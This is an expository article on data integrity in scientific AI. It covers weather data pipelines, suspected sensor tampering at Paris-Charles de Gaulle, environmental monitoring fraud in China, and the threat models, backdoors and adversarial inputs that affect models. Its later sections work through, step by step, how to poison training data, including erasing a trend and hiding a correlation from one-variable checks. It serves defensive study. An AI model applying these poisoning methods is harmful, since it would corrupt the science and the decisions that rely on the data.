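# Data integrity and model robustness in scientific and environmental AI

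## Where scientific AI gets its data and how it can be corrupted

Scientific AI refers to the trained models that researchers and public agencies use to forecast weather, estimate pollution, read satellite images, advise doctors and, increasingly, run whole analyses. The people who build these models seldom collect the data they learn from. The data pipeline runs from measurement through processing, archiving, training and model use to a published result or a decision. Many parties can add or change data along the way. Some have a reason to falsify it, others make mistakes, and training does not distinguish false records from true ones.

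### One pressure reading, from barometer to decision

The barometer at a weather station on land, for example, usually belongs to a national weather service or an airport, and the first people able to change its air pressure reading are those who can reach the instrument or its software. The station then sends its report over a telecommunications network that the World Meteorological Organization runs for its members. *Use of in situ surface observations at ECMWF* (Haiden, Dahoui and colleagues, 2018) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one of the main users of these reports, handles them. The paper counted about 10,000 general-purpose stations and 5,000 aviation stations, with some overlap. Together they send more than 800,000 measurements a day, which nobody inspects by hand.

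ECMWF's software compares each reading with a short forecast for the same place and time. If the two disagree too much, it discards the reading or gives it little weight. This works well for pressure, because the short forecast is usually nearly right. It works less well in tropical cyclones and in regions with few stations, where the forecast may be poor and a bad reading can even gain weight. Each comparison also covers only 12 hours of data, so ECMWF keeps a blacklist for stations that are wrong month after month, which it updates monthly. Software proposes the changes and analysts accept or reject them, but there are so many proposals that Haiden and colleagues concede the analysts can manage only a "cursory evaluation". ECMWF has since rewritten the warning software to catch more faults with fewer false alarms.

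Checks against weather forecasts exposed an error in pressure reports from a Norwegian station. In October 2017 staff at Bergen-Florida moved the barometer from 35.7 to 12.0 metres above sea level. They updated the station's entry in the international database, but the station went on converting its readings to the old height. Near sea level, pressure falls by roughly 1 hectopascal every 8 metres, so the reports were about 3 hectopascals too low. ECMWF noticed the jump, and the American and Japanese centres saw the same jump against their own forecasts, which ruled out a fault in ECMWF's model. According to Haiden and colleagues, a pilot project for sharing such comparisons had been running since 2015, with contributions from ECMWF and its German, American and Japanese counterparts.

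A reading that is not rejected goes into data assimilation, the procedure that combines scattered observations with a short forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere on a grid. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes it as a search for the estimate that best balances its distance from the observations against its distance from the forecast. After this step the Bergen reading is no longer a separate number, but it has moved the values at nearby grid points slightly towards its own.

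Applying the same procedure to decades of past observations produces a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. The most important reanalysis for AI is ECMWF's ERA5, which gives the hourly state of the atmosphere from 1940 onwards. Far fewer people can change ERA5 than can change a station report, and ECMWF does most of the checking itself. Errors still get in. According to ECMWF's documentation, potentially incorrect snow observations entered ERA5 until their effects became noticeable, and ECMWF improved its control of snow data from September 2021.

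Modellers then often get ERA5 from a copy hosted by someone else. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) used one copy from an American research archive and another hosted by Google. A project described in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) used WeatherBench 2, a public collection for testing weather models, and its description says that ERA5 "requires little active intervention from the user". Each host can change its copy, and so can each modelling team. One of the two projects replaced the missing sea temperatures over land with zeros, which was sensible, but a later user of the prepared files would need to know about it. At this stage, modellers largely trust that the earlier checks were sound.

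The trained model also needs an estimate of the current atmosphere to start each forecast. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that a model trained on ERA5 must, in daily operation, start from whatever estimate is available at forecast time, and that different software, with different procedures for handling observations, produces that estimate. Data from one station can therefore reach the same model twice, through old readings in the training set and through the latest reading in the input, with different procedures screening the data each time.

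Researchers often check a model's output against the same archive that supplied its training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), an international comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires the AI part of each model to learn only from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then scores the results against ERA5. It acknowledges that observations constrain some ERA5 variables, such as rainfall, rather poorly. The test uses years the model has not seen, but because the data come from the same source, a model that reproduced an error present in both periods would score well.

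The last step in the chain is a decision based on the model's output. A forecaster may question that output, which is a real safeguard, but some systems have removed this human check. Hatzivasilis, Ioannidis and Hamon, writing in ERCIM News, describe irrigation networks in which soil sensors feed a model and the model's output opens the valves. They note that developers judge many such systems mainly on predictive accuracy and give little attention to what happens when sensor readings are misleading.

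### Integrity, provenance and robustness

Data have integrity if nobody has altered, invented or removed them without authority since the event they record. Their provenance is the record of where they came from, who handled them and what each handler did. A model's robustness is the degree to which its output stays correct when its training data or inputs are corrupt.

Data integrity and model robustness are separate qualities, and improving one does not by itself improve the other. Suppose every thermometer in a region reads one degree too warm for ten years, and a team fits a model that a few strange records can't shift. The model will consistently predict one degree too warm, because its robustness also preserves the false pattern. A model can also fail when its training data is sound. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues on GenCast, Google's weather model, changes only the inputs, not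 the training data.

Provenance is separate from accuracy. A falsified reading can have a complete log, which may help an investigator find out who falsified it but doesn't make the reading true. Sound data can also lack a usable history. ECMWF first publishes recent months of ERA5 in a preliminary form and overwrites them two or three months later. According to ECMWF, users can then no longer get the original from its main data store. A researcher who used the preliminary fields and kept no copy cannot show exactly which data the model used.

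Integrity is also different from accuracy. The Bergen data were wrong even though nobody had tampered with them. A thermometer that someone has warmed with a heater is a borderline case under the definition, because the reading is false before any file exists and every later check of the file will pass.

### What an attacker wants, knows, can reach and must respect

A system's security depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, and a claim that a defence works means little without one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by similar criteria.

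An attacker may aim to make a model useless in general or wrong in one chosen case. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and read the answers. Their access is the data they can write to. Their limits include the attack budget, which is the largest change they can make and can take different forms. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on proving how much poisoning a model can withstand, distinguishes an attacker who may change every training record slightly from one who may change a few records without restriction. A defence against the first kind of attacker may be ineffective against the second.

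The weather attack aims to produce a false forecast for a chosen place. Imgrund and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the model, which they consider plausible because developers generally publish the leading weather models. The attacker can alter the observations of a polar-orbiting satellite, but the changes must stay within the normal noise of each variable and average to zero.

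Four kinds of attack recur in the literature. Data poisoning changes training data so that the model makes the errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An adversarial input is one slightly altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Physical tampering acts on the instrument or its surroundings. The table's scientific cases of poisoning and backdoors are both hypothetical and draw on *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026).

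| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Limits | Scientific example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A model that errs generally or on chosen cases | Often none of the model | Some training records | Number of records, or size of each change | Altered historical weather data that bias climate projections (Chaturvedi and colleagues) |
| Backdoor | A model that is accurate until a trigger appears | The training data; the model may be unknown | Training records and, later, an input | Accuracy on normal inputs must hold up | A laboratory automation model that spoils an experiment when one chemical identifier appears (Chaturvedi and colleagues) |
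| Adversarial input | A wrong output for a chosen case | From full knowledge to queries only | Inputs to the finished model | Changes must pass as noise | Slightly altered satellite observations that produce a false storm forecast (Imgrund and colleagues) |
| Physical tampering | A false reading | None of the model | The instrument or its surroundings | Few instruments; values must look plausible | Warming the air around an official thermometer |

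Testing a model on clean data may reveal flipped labels but miss a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts flipped labels, a form of poisoning that researchers use to study general loss of accuracy, with backdoors, which can leave accuracy on clean data almost intact. A backdoor requires more of the attacker, though. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input, because someone has to plant the trigger and then someone has to present it to the model. It doesn't necessarily require inside knowledge of the model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which studies models that forecast traffic or power use, assumes an attacker who has the full training set but knows nothing about the model that others will train on it.

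Physical tampering can affect the data in the other rows too. If someone warms a thermometer, the reading is a false input that day and, once archived, a false training record for years.

### Attack, fraud and error

The same wrong number can result from an attack, fraud for gain, or an honest error. In an attack, someone intends to make a model or a decision go wrong. In fraud for gain, someone wants money or a permit, and the model that later learns from the false figure is not the target. The suspected interference with a weather sensor at a Paris airport is an example. An honest error, like Bergen's, is unintentional. Quality control checks only the number, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

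Accidental errors, such as those from a misplaced barometer, are not tailored to pass a data check. An attacker who knows the check's tolerance will keep false data within it, as will a fraudster with something to lose.

Errors chosen by an attacker can also distort a model's output more than random errors of the same size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of *n* readings, *y* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and each reading is too high or too low by *ε*. If the signs of the errors are random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in *y* is *ε*√(Σ *w*ᵢ²). If an attacker raises each reading with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight, nothing cancels, and the error in *y* is *ε* Σ|*w*ᵢ|. When the weights are equal in size, the attacker's error is √*n* times the typical random error, or 100 times for 10,000 readings.

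For small changes around a given input, many real models behave roughly like weighted sums, and an attacker with white-box access can compute the weights. Checking for an overall bias helps little, because if half the weights are positive and half negative, the chosen errors add up to zero across the network and still push the output as far as they can. The zero-mean limit in the weather attack therefore restricts the attacker less than it seems to. In poisoning, the attacker applies the same idea to training records, searching for the false records that move the trained model furthest.

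Unintentional errors can also fail to average out. Haiden and colleagues warn that persistent large errors, if many stations share them, can shift the analysis significantly even though each has little weight. The direction of such errors is accidental, whereas an attacker can choose errors for their effect on the decisions made from a forecast. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that forecast conditions on local power grids. It selects false forecasts for the damage they do to the operator's later planning, while earlier work had mostly tried to make the forecast error large.

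### Why science is exposed

Much of the risk comes from useful scientific habits such as sharing data archives, which saves enormous effort and makes results comparable but also lets one fault reach everyone. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 American forecasters and meteorologists, and in ten of the interviews ERA5 came up almost as soon as AI did. Martin and Lin write that all current AI weather models had been trained on it. "Same damn data set," said the head of one private weather company. Two interviewees pointed to distortions in ERA5 that other reanalyses might not share. So if five AI models agree on a forecast, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have inherited the same mistake.

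Some companies now want to train directly on observations instead of the reanalysis. That would end the dependence on a single archive, but it would presumably also remove the comparison with a physics-based forecast that protects the archive, unless each company builds a substitute. Loosely supervised observations are plentiful. In 2018, Haiden and colleagues put one commercial network of private weather stations at more than 250,000 members, with variable quality, and judged winds from amateur stations generally unusable.

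Open repositories make data poisoning even easier. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attacker who, without breaking into any system, downloads a public dataset, alters it and uploads it again for AI research agents to find. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) argues more generally that poisoning spreads through ordinary reuse of public data and models, which puts it within reach of insiders and poorly funded groups as well as states.

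In the threat model, an attacker's knowledge comes from open model weights, the published parameters of a trained model. Anyone can check the results in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), a study of temperature bias in AI models, because the parameters of one climate model it uses are on the public platform Hugging Face and the forecasts of two others are in a public cloud store. An attacker can download the same files and practice an attack in private.

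Forecasting also depends on trust between institutions. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used in assimilation, according to figures Imgrund and colleagues cite, and agencies in the United States, China, India, Japan and Europe operate them. Each forecasting centre depends on instruments it cannot inspect, and an operator could alter its own data on purpose. Sharing data also helps centres find faults. The Bergen fault came to light because three centres had the same readings and compared their results. This kind of comparison works when one station disagrees with three independent forecasts, but it would work much less well if all three forecasts already included the same false data.

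### The missing benchmarks

How well do scientific models stand up to any of this? For language models, hardly anyone has a standard way to find out. Chaturvedi and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, surveyed the literature in March 2026 and sorted the threats to language models in science into eight categories. Four arise while a model is in use: manipulation of scientific claims, leaks of confidential data, evasion of ethical constraints, and disruption of computing resources. The other four they class as training-time threats:

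- experimental data corruption, which is poisoning of the training data;
- embedded scientific bias, their name for backdoors;
- literature retrieval distortion, the corruption of databases from which a model fetches documents;
- research pipeline manipulation, which targets the training process itself, for example through a malicious model file.

The scheme's placement of retrieval is debatable, since a model consults a retrieval database when it answers a question, long after training. The scheme is still useful for showing where tests exist. Chaturvedi and colleagues found a "near-total absence" of formal benchmarks, meaning shared test sets with agreed scoring, for poisoning, backdoors and denial of service in scientific and biomedical fields. General research on poisoning has plenty of test material, but much of it has little to do with science. For example, the 2026 comparison of flipped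 labels and backdoors used small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) has since closed part of the gap with a benchmark of medical exam questions, each paired with a misleading passage or a corrupted chain of reasoning that supports a particular wrong answer. In a blinded audit, human reviewers judged 93.9% of the accepted items plausible and supportive of the wrong answer. Among models that simply relied on this material, false passages reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 33.3%, and corrupted reasoning reduced it from 86.2% to 59.1%. The benchmark corrupts what a model reads when answering, not its training data, so the Argonne finding still stands for poisoning in the strict sense.

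## False readings at the sensor and the monitoring agency

The simplest way to get a false number into a scientific model is to interfere with the instrument or the sample. Someone who heats a thermometer or fills a sample bottle from the tap needs no password or knowledge of machine learning, and the false reading enters the data pipeline as an official measurement. In the known and suspected cases, the motives were to win a bet, make a city look cleaner, or get a factory past the regulator.

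### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. At about half past six in the evening on 6 April 2026, the station's temperature reading rose by 4 °C in 12 minutes and dropped back five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). A sharper spike followed on the evening of 15 April. Station data cited in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report, show that the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. Each spike set the highest temperature of its day.

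People had bet on that number on Polymarket, an online prediction market where users trade contracts on real events. As Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains, a contract costs about 20 cents if traders give the event a 20% chance, and its price approaches a dollar as the event becomes certain. The Paris temperature contracts depended on the daily high at this one station, with no averaging across the city and no human check.

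DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* (2026) reports that a user called Hoaqin, whose account was less than 30 days old, won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 that the temperature would reach 21 °C on 6 April. Hoaqin then collected another $2,200 for betting that the day's high would not be 18 °C. Clubic's figure of $16,500 is close to the sum of the two wins, but Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, puts one user's profit for that day at almost €30,000.

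The bet that drew the most attention came on 15 April. A user called xX25Xx staked $119 against a high of 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The payout implies odds of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the user's typical wager, and the user later deleted the account. Traders put roughly $1.4 million into the Paris contracts across the two days, and the volume on each day was more than double the usual.

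A winning bet does not prove tampering, because weather enthusiasts follow the station's minute-by-minute readings and a quick trader could have bought as soon as the temperature moved. Another user, Jiuzhou, turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22 °C on 15 April. That payout implies odds of about one in six, which would fit a purchase during the spike as well as one by somebody who knew it was coming.

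People outside Météo-France raised the alarm about the readings. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged both spikes. Some Polymarket traders also questioned the results. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who once worked at Météo-France, was among those who reported the data to the agency. He watches the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when a measurement crosses a set limit. Any automatic checks Météo-France ran did not keep the spikes out of the figures used to settle the bets.

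Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The most popular theory on the forums is that someone heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer. Hallali considers this feasible because a portable heat source held near the sensor housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees. Access would have been easy, since Clubic describes a one-metre-high fence beside a public road, with no camera covering the area. A padlock appeared on the door of the sensor's shelter after the suspicions became public.

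Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. According to Mealha, it neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the bets. Each contract still depended on one thermometer after the switch. Pilots and air traffic controllers had also relied on the readings from Charles de Gaulle for tasks including take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, and Hallali warned that errors in them can be dangerous.

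The cause is still unproven. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The notice, which announced an order to block Polymarket's website in France, says only that sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket (2026) replied on 22 July that it would challenge the order and was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. A month later, Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) still described the manipulation as presumed. No arrest, charge or official finding has become public since.

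### Officials and private laboratories in China

The suspected fraud in Paris needed a false temperature for a few minutes, but local officials and companies in China have had reasons to keep pollution readings low for years. TRT World reported that officials in Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, and Xinyang, in Henan, had sprayed water on their cities' air quality sensors. Both cities are major producers of metals such as aluminium and copper. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed sensors with cotton and removed surveillance tapes. These cases occurred between 2014, when China's "war on pollution" began, and March 2018, when the government replaced the environment ministry that had announced the officials' punishments.

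Spraying water near an air monitor's inlet washes some particles out of the air, and cotton at the inlet filters out others. The instrument then correctly measures air that is cleaner than the air people are breathing. Officials can also claim an innocent purpose for the spraying, since cities do spray water to settle dust. The ministry said that spraying a sampling point disrupted monitoring whether or not the officials admitted intent and whether or not the readings had changed much. The local governments dismissed the officials responsible or gave them administrative punishments.

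In response, the ministry put all 1,436 of its monitoring stations under central control and denied local authorities access to the equipment. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, since poor readings embarrass those authorities, but someone spraying water at a station may not need access to the equipment. The change also did little about the figures that companies supply themselves. The ministry had accused firms in Henan of submitting fraudulent emissions data the year before the spraying cases, and some firms avoided monitoring by operating only at night.

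By 2026 attention had moved to private monitoring firms, which companies hire to measure their pollution. China Central Television's programme *Financial Investigation* exposed several of their practices, which the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) recounted in a commentary, *守好环保监测“耳目”，严防数据造假牟利* (2026). Some firms passed off white noise from an office as noise measured at a building site. Others replaced wastewater and groundwater samples with tap water or ditch water. For soil surveys, staff posed for photographs and skipped the proper fieldwork.

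The arrangement saved the polluter the cost of treatment and helped it avoid penalties, while the monitoring firm won business by selling acceptable results. The commentary points out that dishonest firms kept complete files that followed the standard procedure, so an inspector who read only the paperwork would find nothing wrong. The samples had a detailed but false provenance record.

The law was already strict when the broadcast appeared. The Ecological and Environmental Monitoring Regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, provide for heavy fines, bans from the industry and criminal prosecution. The Ecological and Environmental Code followed on 15 August. According to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026), the Code explicitly prohibits:

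- interfering with sampling or substituting samples;
- altering the conditions under which monitoring takes place;
- conducting sham monitoring;
- tampering with records or fabricating them.

The list closely matches the known cases. Spraying a sensor alters the monitoring conditions, filling a groundwater sample bottle with tap water substitutes the sample, and a soil survey consisting of photographs is sham monitoring.

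Existing laws had evidently not stopped the trade in false data. On 19 September the environment ministry announced a three-stage campaign to find problems across the sector, correct them, and set standard procedures. Huang Runqiu, the minister, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem and called for zero tolerance. In the first stage, the agencies are to inspect themselves and list their own faults. A firm that invents measurements has little reason to report itself, which is presumably why the ministry also promised spot checks for concealed problems and sham corrections. The Beijing Youth Daily commentary had complained that some regulators still acted mostly after the event and saw too little of the fieldwork.

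### How analysts detect false readings

Comparison with neighbouring stations is the natural test for a case like the Paris one. An analyst estimates what a station should read from the stations around it, after allowing for height and for any usual difference between the sites. If *x* is the actual reading, *x̂* the estimate and *σ* the typical size of the disagreement between them, the analyst computes

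*z* = (*x* − *x̂*) / *σ*

and looks into any reading for which *z* is far from zero. On 6 April the stations around Paris stayed near 18 °C while the airport reached about 22 °C. If the airport normally agrees with its neighbours to within about 1 °C, *z* is 4. For the 15 April spike the French analytics firm Bubblemaps made a simpler version of the comparison and found no other station in the area with the same jump.

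The choice of limit is a compromise between false alarms and missed forgeries. If differences between honest readings follow a normal distribution, a *z* of 4 or more in either direction occurs about once in 16,000 readings. The land stations that report to ECMWF send more than 800,000 measurements a day, so this limit would produce about 50 false alarms daily from those stations alone, and probably more, since real weather produces extreme differences more often than the normal distribution predicts. A looser limit reduces false alarms but lets larger falsifications pass. The test is also weak where stations are sparse or where someone has tampered with the neighbours too. For example, if officials spray every monitor in a city, the false readings will match one another.

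Analysts can also test whether different measurements from the same place are physically consistent. For example, warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by a predictable amount. Warming from 16.9 to 21.9 °C should reduce it by about a quarter, such as from 60% to 44%. If the thermometer showed that rise over 12 minutes and the humidity sensor beside it showed no change, an analyst would suspect the thermometer, because the amount of water vapour in the air would have had to increase by over a third in that time.

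At Charles de Gaulle the humidity did fall, so the 15 April readings may well pass this check. The fall is evidence that the air around the instruments became warmer, which counts against a simple thermometer fault or someone editing the temperature alone. It is quite consistent with someone using a hairdryer. It is also consistent with a heat burst, a rare event in which air sinking from a dying thunderstorm warms and dries the surface within minutes, even after dark. But heat bursts usually bring strong gusts and affect far more than one sensor. Clubic cites the meteorologist Paul Marquis, founder of E-Meteo Service, who considered the 6 April spike anything but natural because other stations had recorded no similar jump and no change in wind or humidity. Natural explanations look unlikely only when readings from neighbouring stations are considered together with the physical evidence.

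The same reasoning can expose some swapped samples. Tap water often contains residual chlorine, which groundwater normally lacks, and office noise is much steadier than the noise of drills and lorries. But a firm can pass the chlorine test by filling its bottles from a ditch, and one that knows which properties the regulator compares can invent consistent values for them.

Another approach is to look for the effect of an incentive in a long series of readings. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang studied the air pollution data that Chinese cities reported for 2001 to 2010 in *Effortless Perfection* (2014). A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower, and officials had reason to want as many of these days as possible. For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), an index of 100 corresponded to 150 micrograms per cubic metre. Without manipulation, days slightly below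 the limit should be about as common as days slightly above it, because the weather doesn't depend on where a government sets the limit.

Ghanem and Zhang tested for a sudden break in the frequency of readings at the limit. They estimated the frequency as values approached the limit from below and from above, then checked whether the two estimates matched there. As a simplified example, suppose a city has 60 days within a few index points of the limit. With no manipulation, about 30 should fall on each side. If 40 fall just below and 20 just above, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about once in 70 times.

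About half of the cities reported PM10 levels with a suspicious break at the limit. Chance cannot account for that many, since a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag only about one city in twenty. The suspicious reporting also tended to occur on days when it was hardest to detect, which an instrument fault would not easily explain. Ghanem and Zhang were still right to call their evidence suggestive, because a city that closed a few factories whenever the index was about to pass 100 could produce a similar break while reporting its measurements honestly.

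The break does not show which days are false, and it disappears if officials lower every reading by the same amount. The test needs only the suspect data, which is its great advantage; other studies of Chinese air data compared official figures with readings from automated monitors or the US embassy's instruments. The test would have been useless in Paris because only two evenings were suspect.

Statistical checks may not detect a firm that fabricates plausible results and files perfect paperwork, so somebody has to take another sample. The Beijing Youth Daily commentary recommends random retests, anonymous verification and inspections by teams from other regions, which make it harder for local regulators to protect local firms. It also calls for location tracking, video of the whole process and a unique code for every sample, which make it harder to hide a swapped sample. By contrast, a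 digital signature on a sensor's output would not expose a heated thermometer, because the station would sign the false temperature.

### What false readings do to a model

Nobody has shown that any of these cases corrupted an AI system. In Paris, the documented result is that bets paid out on suspect readings under Polymarket's settlement rule, which is not a trained model. In China, the false figures concealed pollution from regulators and the public. A model may still have learned from some of these false or suspect readings. Zonebourse reports that the Charles de Gaulle readings pass into public databases. Training data drawn from those databases will include the two spikes unless someone has removed them.

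The damage from two spikes would usually be small, but it depends on how the modeller summarises the data. Even if the full 4 °C error of 6 April had lasted for all 17 minutes, it would have raised that day's average temperature by less than 0.05 °C, and the spike might not appear at all in data with one reading per hour. A spike can affect the daily high much more. The high on 15 April was recorded as 21.9 °C when it should apparently have been 18.8 °C, which raises the month's average daily high by about 0.1 °C. Such days are especially important when training a model to predict heat extremes.

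A spike matters more to a model that is using the station's data at that moment. If a simple model forecasts the temperature an hour ahead by adding 80% of the latest reading to 20% of the seasonal average, a reading that is 5 °C too high makes the forecast 4 °C too high. The error ends soon after the heating does, but an automatic system may already have acted on the forecast, as in the irrigation networks where a model's output opens the valves.

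Years of falsely low pollution readings do more harm in training, because the model learns them as a pattern. Suppose that in certain weather the true PM10 level is 160, above the old Chinese limit of 150, and that officials report 145 on 60% of such days. A model that minimises squared error learns the average of the reported values, which is 151. A model that minimises absolute error learns the median, which is 145, so it predicts a blue-sky day every time. Modellers often choose the second method because a few outliers hardly affect it, but that robustness fails here because most of the reported values are false.

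Tests against the same monitor would not reveal the error, which can also affect estimates for places where nobody tampered with a monitor. Researchers estimate pollution in areas without monitors by training models to relate satellite images to readings on the ground. A model that has learned to match thick haze with low readings in one city will underestimate pollution wherever satellite images show similar haze.

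If factories buy false clean results from private laboratories, a model that helps a regulator choose which factories to inspect could rate them as low risk, and the regulator would send inspectors elsewhere. Fewer visits would mean fewer genuine samples to contradict the false results, so the next version of the model would be even more likely to rate those factories as low risk. Choosing some inspections at random, without the model, would stop this feedback loop.

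## Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data chooses false records for their effect on the model trained on them, unlike someone who heats a thermometer to win a bet.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Researchers usually describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker wants to

maximise *A*(*θ̂*(*D*′)) over all *D*′ in *B*(*D*),

where *θ̂*(*D*′) is the *θ* that minimises Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*), summed over the records (*x*, *y*) in *D*′.

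The second line describes ordinary training, which the developer carries out in good faith. Each record pairs an input *x*, such as a satellite image, with a target *y*, such as the pollution level on the ground. The model *f* has adjustable parameters *θ* and makes the prediction *f*(*x*; *θ*) for *x*. The loss *ℓ* measures how far a prediction is from its target, and training finds the parameters *θ̂* that minimize the total loss.

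The first line describes the attacker's choice of *D*′, an altered version of the clean dataset *D*. *B*(*D*) contains every altered version that the attack budget allows, for example all those that differ from *D* in at most 50 records. *A* is the attacker's score for the trained model. The attacker cannot change *θ* directly and can only influence it by choosing the *D*′ on which the developer trains the model.

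*A* depends on the attacker's goal. To degrade the whole model, the attacker sets *A* to the average loss on clean test data. To cause an error in one case, such as the flood forecast for a particular river, the attacker uses an *A* that measures how close that prediction is to the attacker's preferred value. For a backdoor, *A* increases with wrong outputs on inputs that contain the trigger and decreases with any loss of accuracy on inputs without it.

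*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares flipped labels with backdoors. Random wrong labels on 20% of the digit images cut the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%. For the backdoor, 5% of the training images were given a small white square in the corner and labelled as zeros. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 90.1%, but the classifier read 98.6% of the other digits as zeros when they carried the square. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to the wrong labels, but this tolerance did not protect it from the backdoor, which worked every time on the digit images.

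For most models the attacker cannot solve the double problem exactly, since every candidate *D*′ would need its own training run. A straight line fitted by least squares is an exception because its best parameters have a simple formula, so an attacker can work out the attack by hand.

### Erasing a ten-year trend

Suppose ten yearly values follow *y* = 0.2*t* for *t* = 0 to 9, so that they rise steadily from 0 to 1.8. The least-squares slope is

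*b* = Σ (*t* − 4.5)*y* / 82.5,

where 4.5 is the average of *t* and 82.5 is the sum of the squares (*t* − 4.5)². For the clean data *b* is 0.2. Adding Δ to the value for year *t* changes the slope by (*t* − 4.5)Δ/82.5, so values in the middle hardly matter and the two ends matter most.

An attacker who can change only one value should therefore choose the first or last. Changing the last value by Δ changes the slope by (4.5/82.5)Δ, or about 0.055Δ. Erasing the trend requires a slope change of −0.2, so Δ must be about −3.67. The last value then falls from 1.8 to −1.87, far below everything else in the record, and anyone who plots the series will see it.

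The attack is much less conspicuous with two changes. If the attacker raises the first value and lowers the last by the same amount *δ*, the slope changes by −(9/82.5)*δ*, and the trend disappears when *δ* is about 1.83. The series then starts at 1.83 and ends at −0.03, both very close to the original range. An attacker who can change all ten values needs to raise the first five and lower the last five by only 0.66 each. A limit on the size of each change but not on the number of changes can therefore allow a stronger attack than it appears to.

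The attacker can change the trend without inventing any numbers. Swapping the first and last values reduces the slope from 0.2 to less than 0.004, but the record still contains the same ten values, so its average and spread are unchanged.

Trends in longer records are harder to distort. With 30 yearly values and the same trend, the attacker would have to lower the last value by 31 to erase the trend. Slope estimates designed to tolerate outliers would resist both the single change and the exchange, but least squares remains a standard choice, and many larger models also minimise squared error.

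### False associations in normal-looking data

Swapping measurements between the two ends of a record can distort its trend because a trend is an association between the year and the measured value. Each variable still looks normal on its own. Many scientific findings are also associations between two variables, such as dose and response, or air pollution and illness. Routine data checks often examine one variable at a time, so they can miss this kind of tampering. For example, the test that exposed suspicious Chinese air data looked only at how often each pollution level occurred.

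Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, turned this weakness into a general attack. For two yes-or-no variables, let *a* be the share of records with neither property, *d* the share with both, and *b* and *c* the shares with only one of them. The attacker adds *ε* to *a* and *d* and subtracts *ε* from *b* and *c*. Every total for a single variable is the sum of one share that gained *ε* and one that lost it, so the totals don't change and checking one variable at a time can't detect the attack.

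For example, a dataset might contain hospital records from 200 days, half of them with polluted air. The arrows show how the attacker changes the number of days in each group.

| | High admissions | Low admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted days | 70 → 50 | 30 → 50 | 100 |
| Clean days | 30 → 50 | 70 → 50 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the true data, admissions were high on 70% of polluted days and 30% of clean ones. The attacker swaps the admission figures of 20 polluted days with high admissions and 20 clean days with low admissions. This removes the correlation between pollution and admissions without changing the number of polluted days or the number of days with high admissions. Mohus and colleagues prove that *ε* = *bc* − *ad* always removes the correlation completely. Here *ε* is 0.15² − 0.35² = −0.10, which corresponds to 20 of the 200 days. Other values of *ε*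 can create a correlation where there was none.

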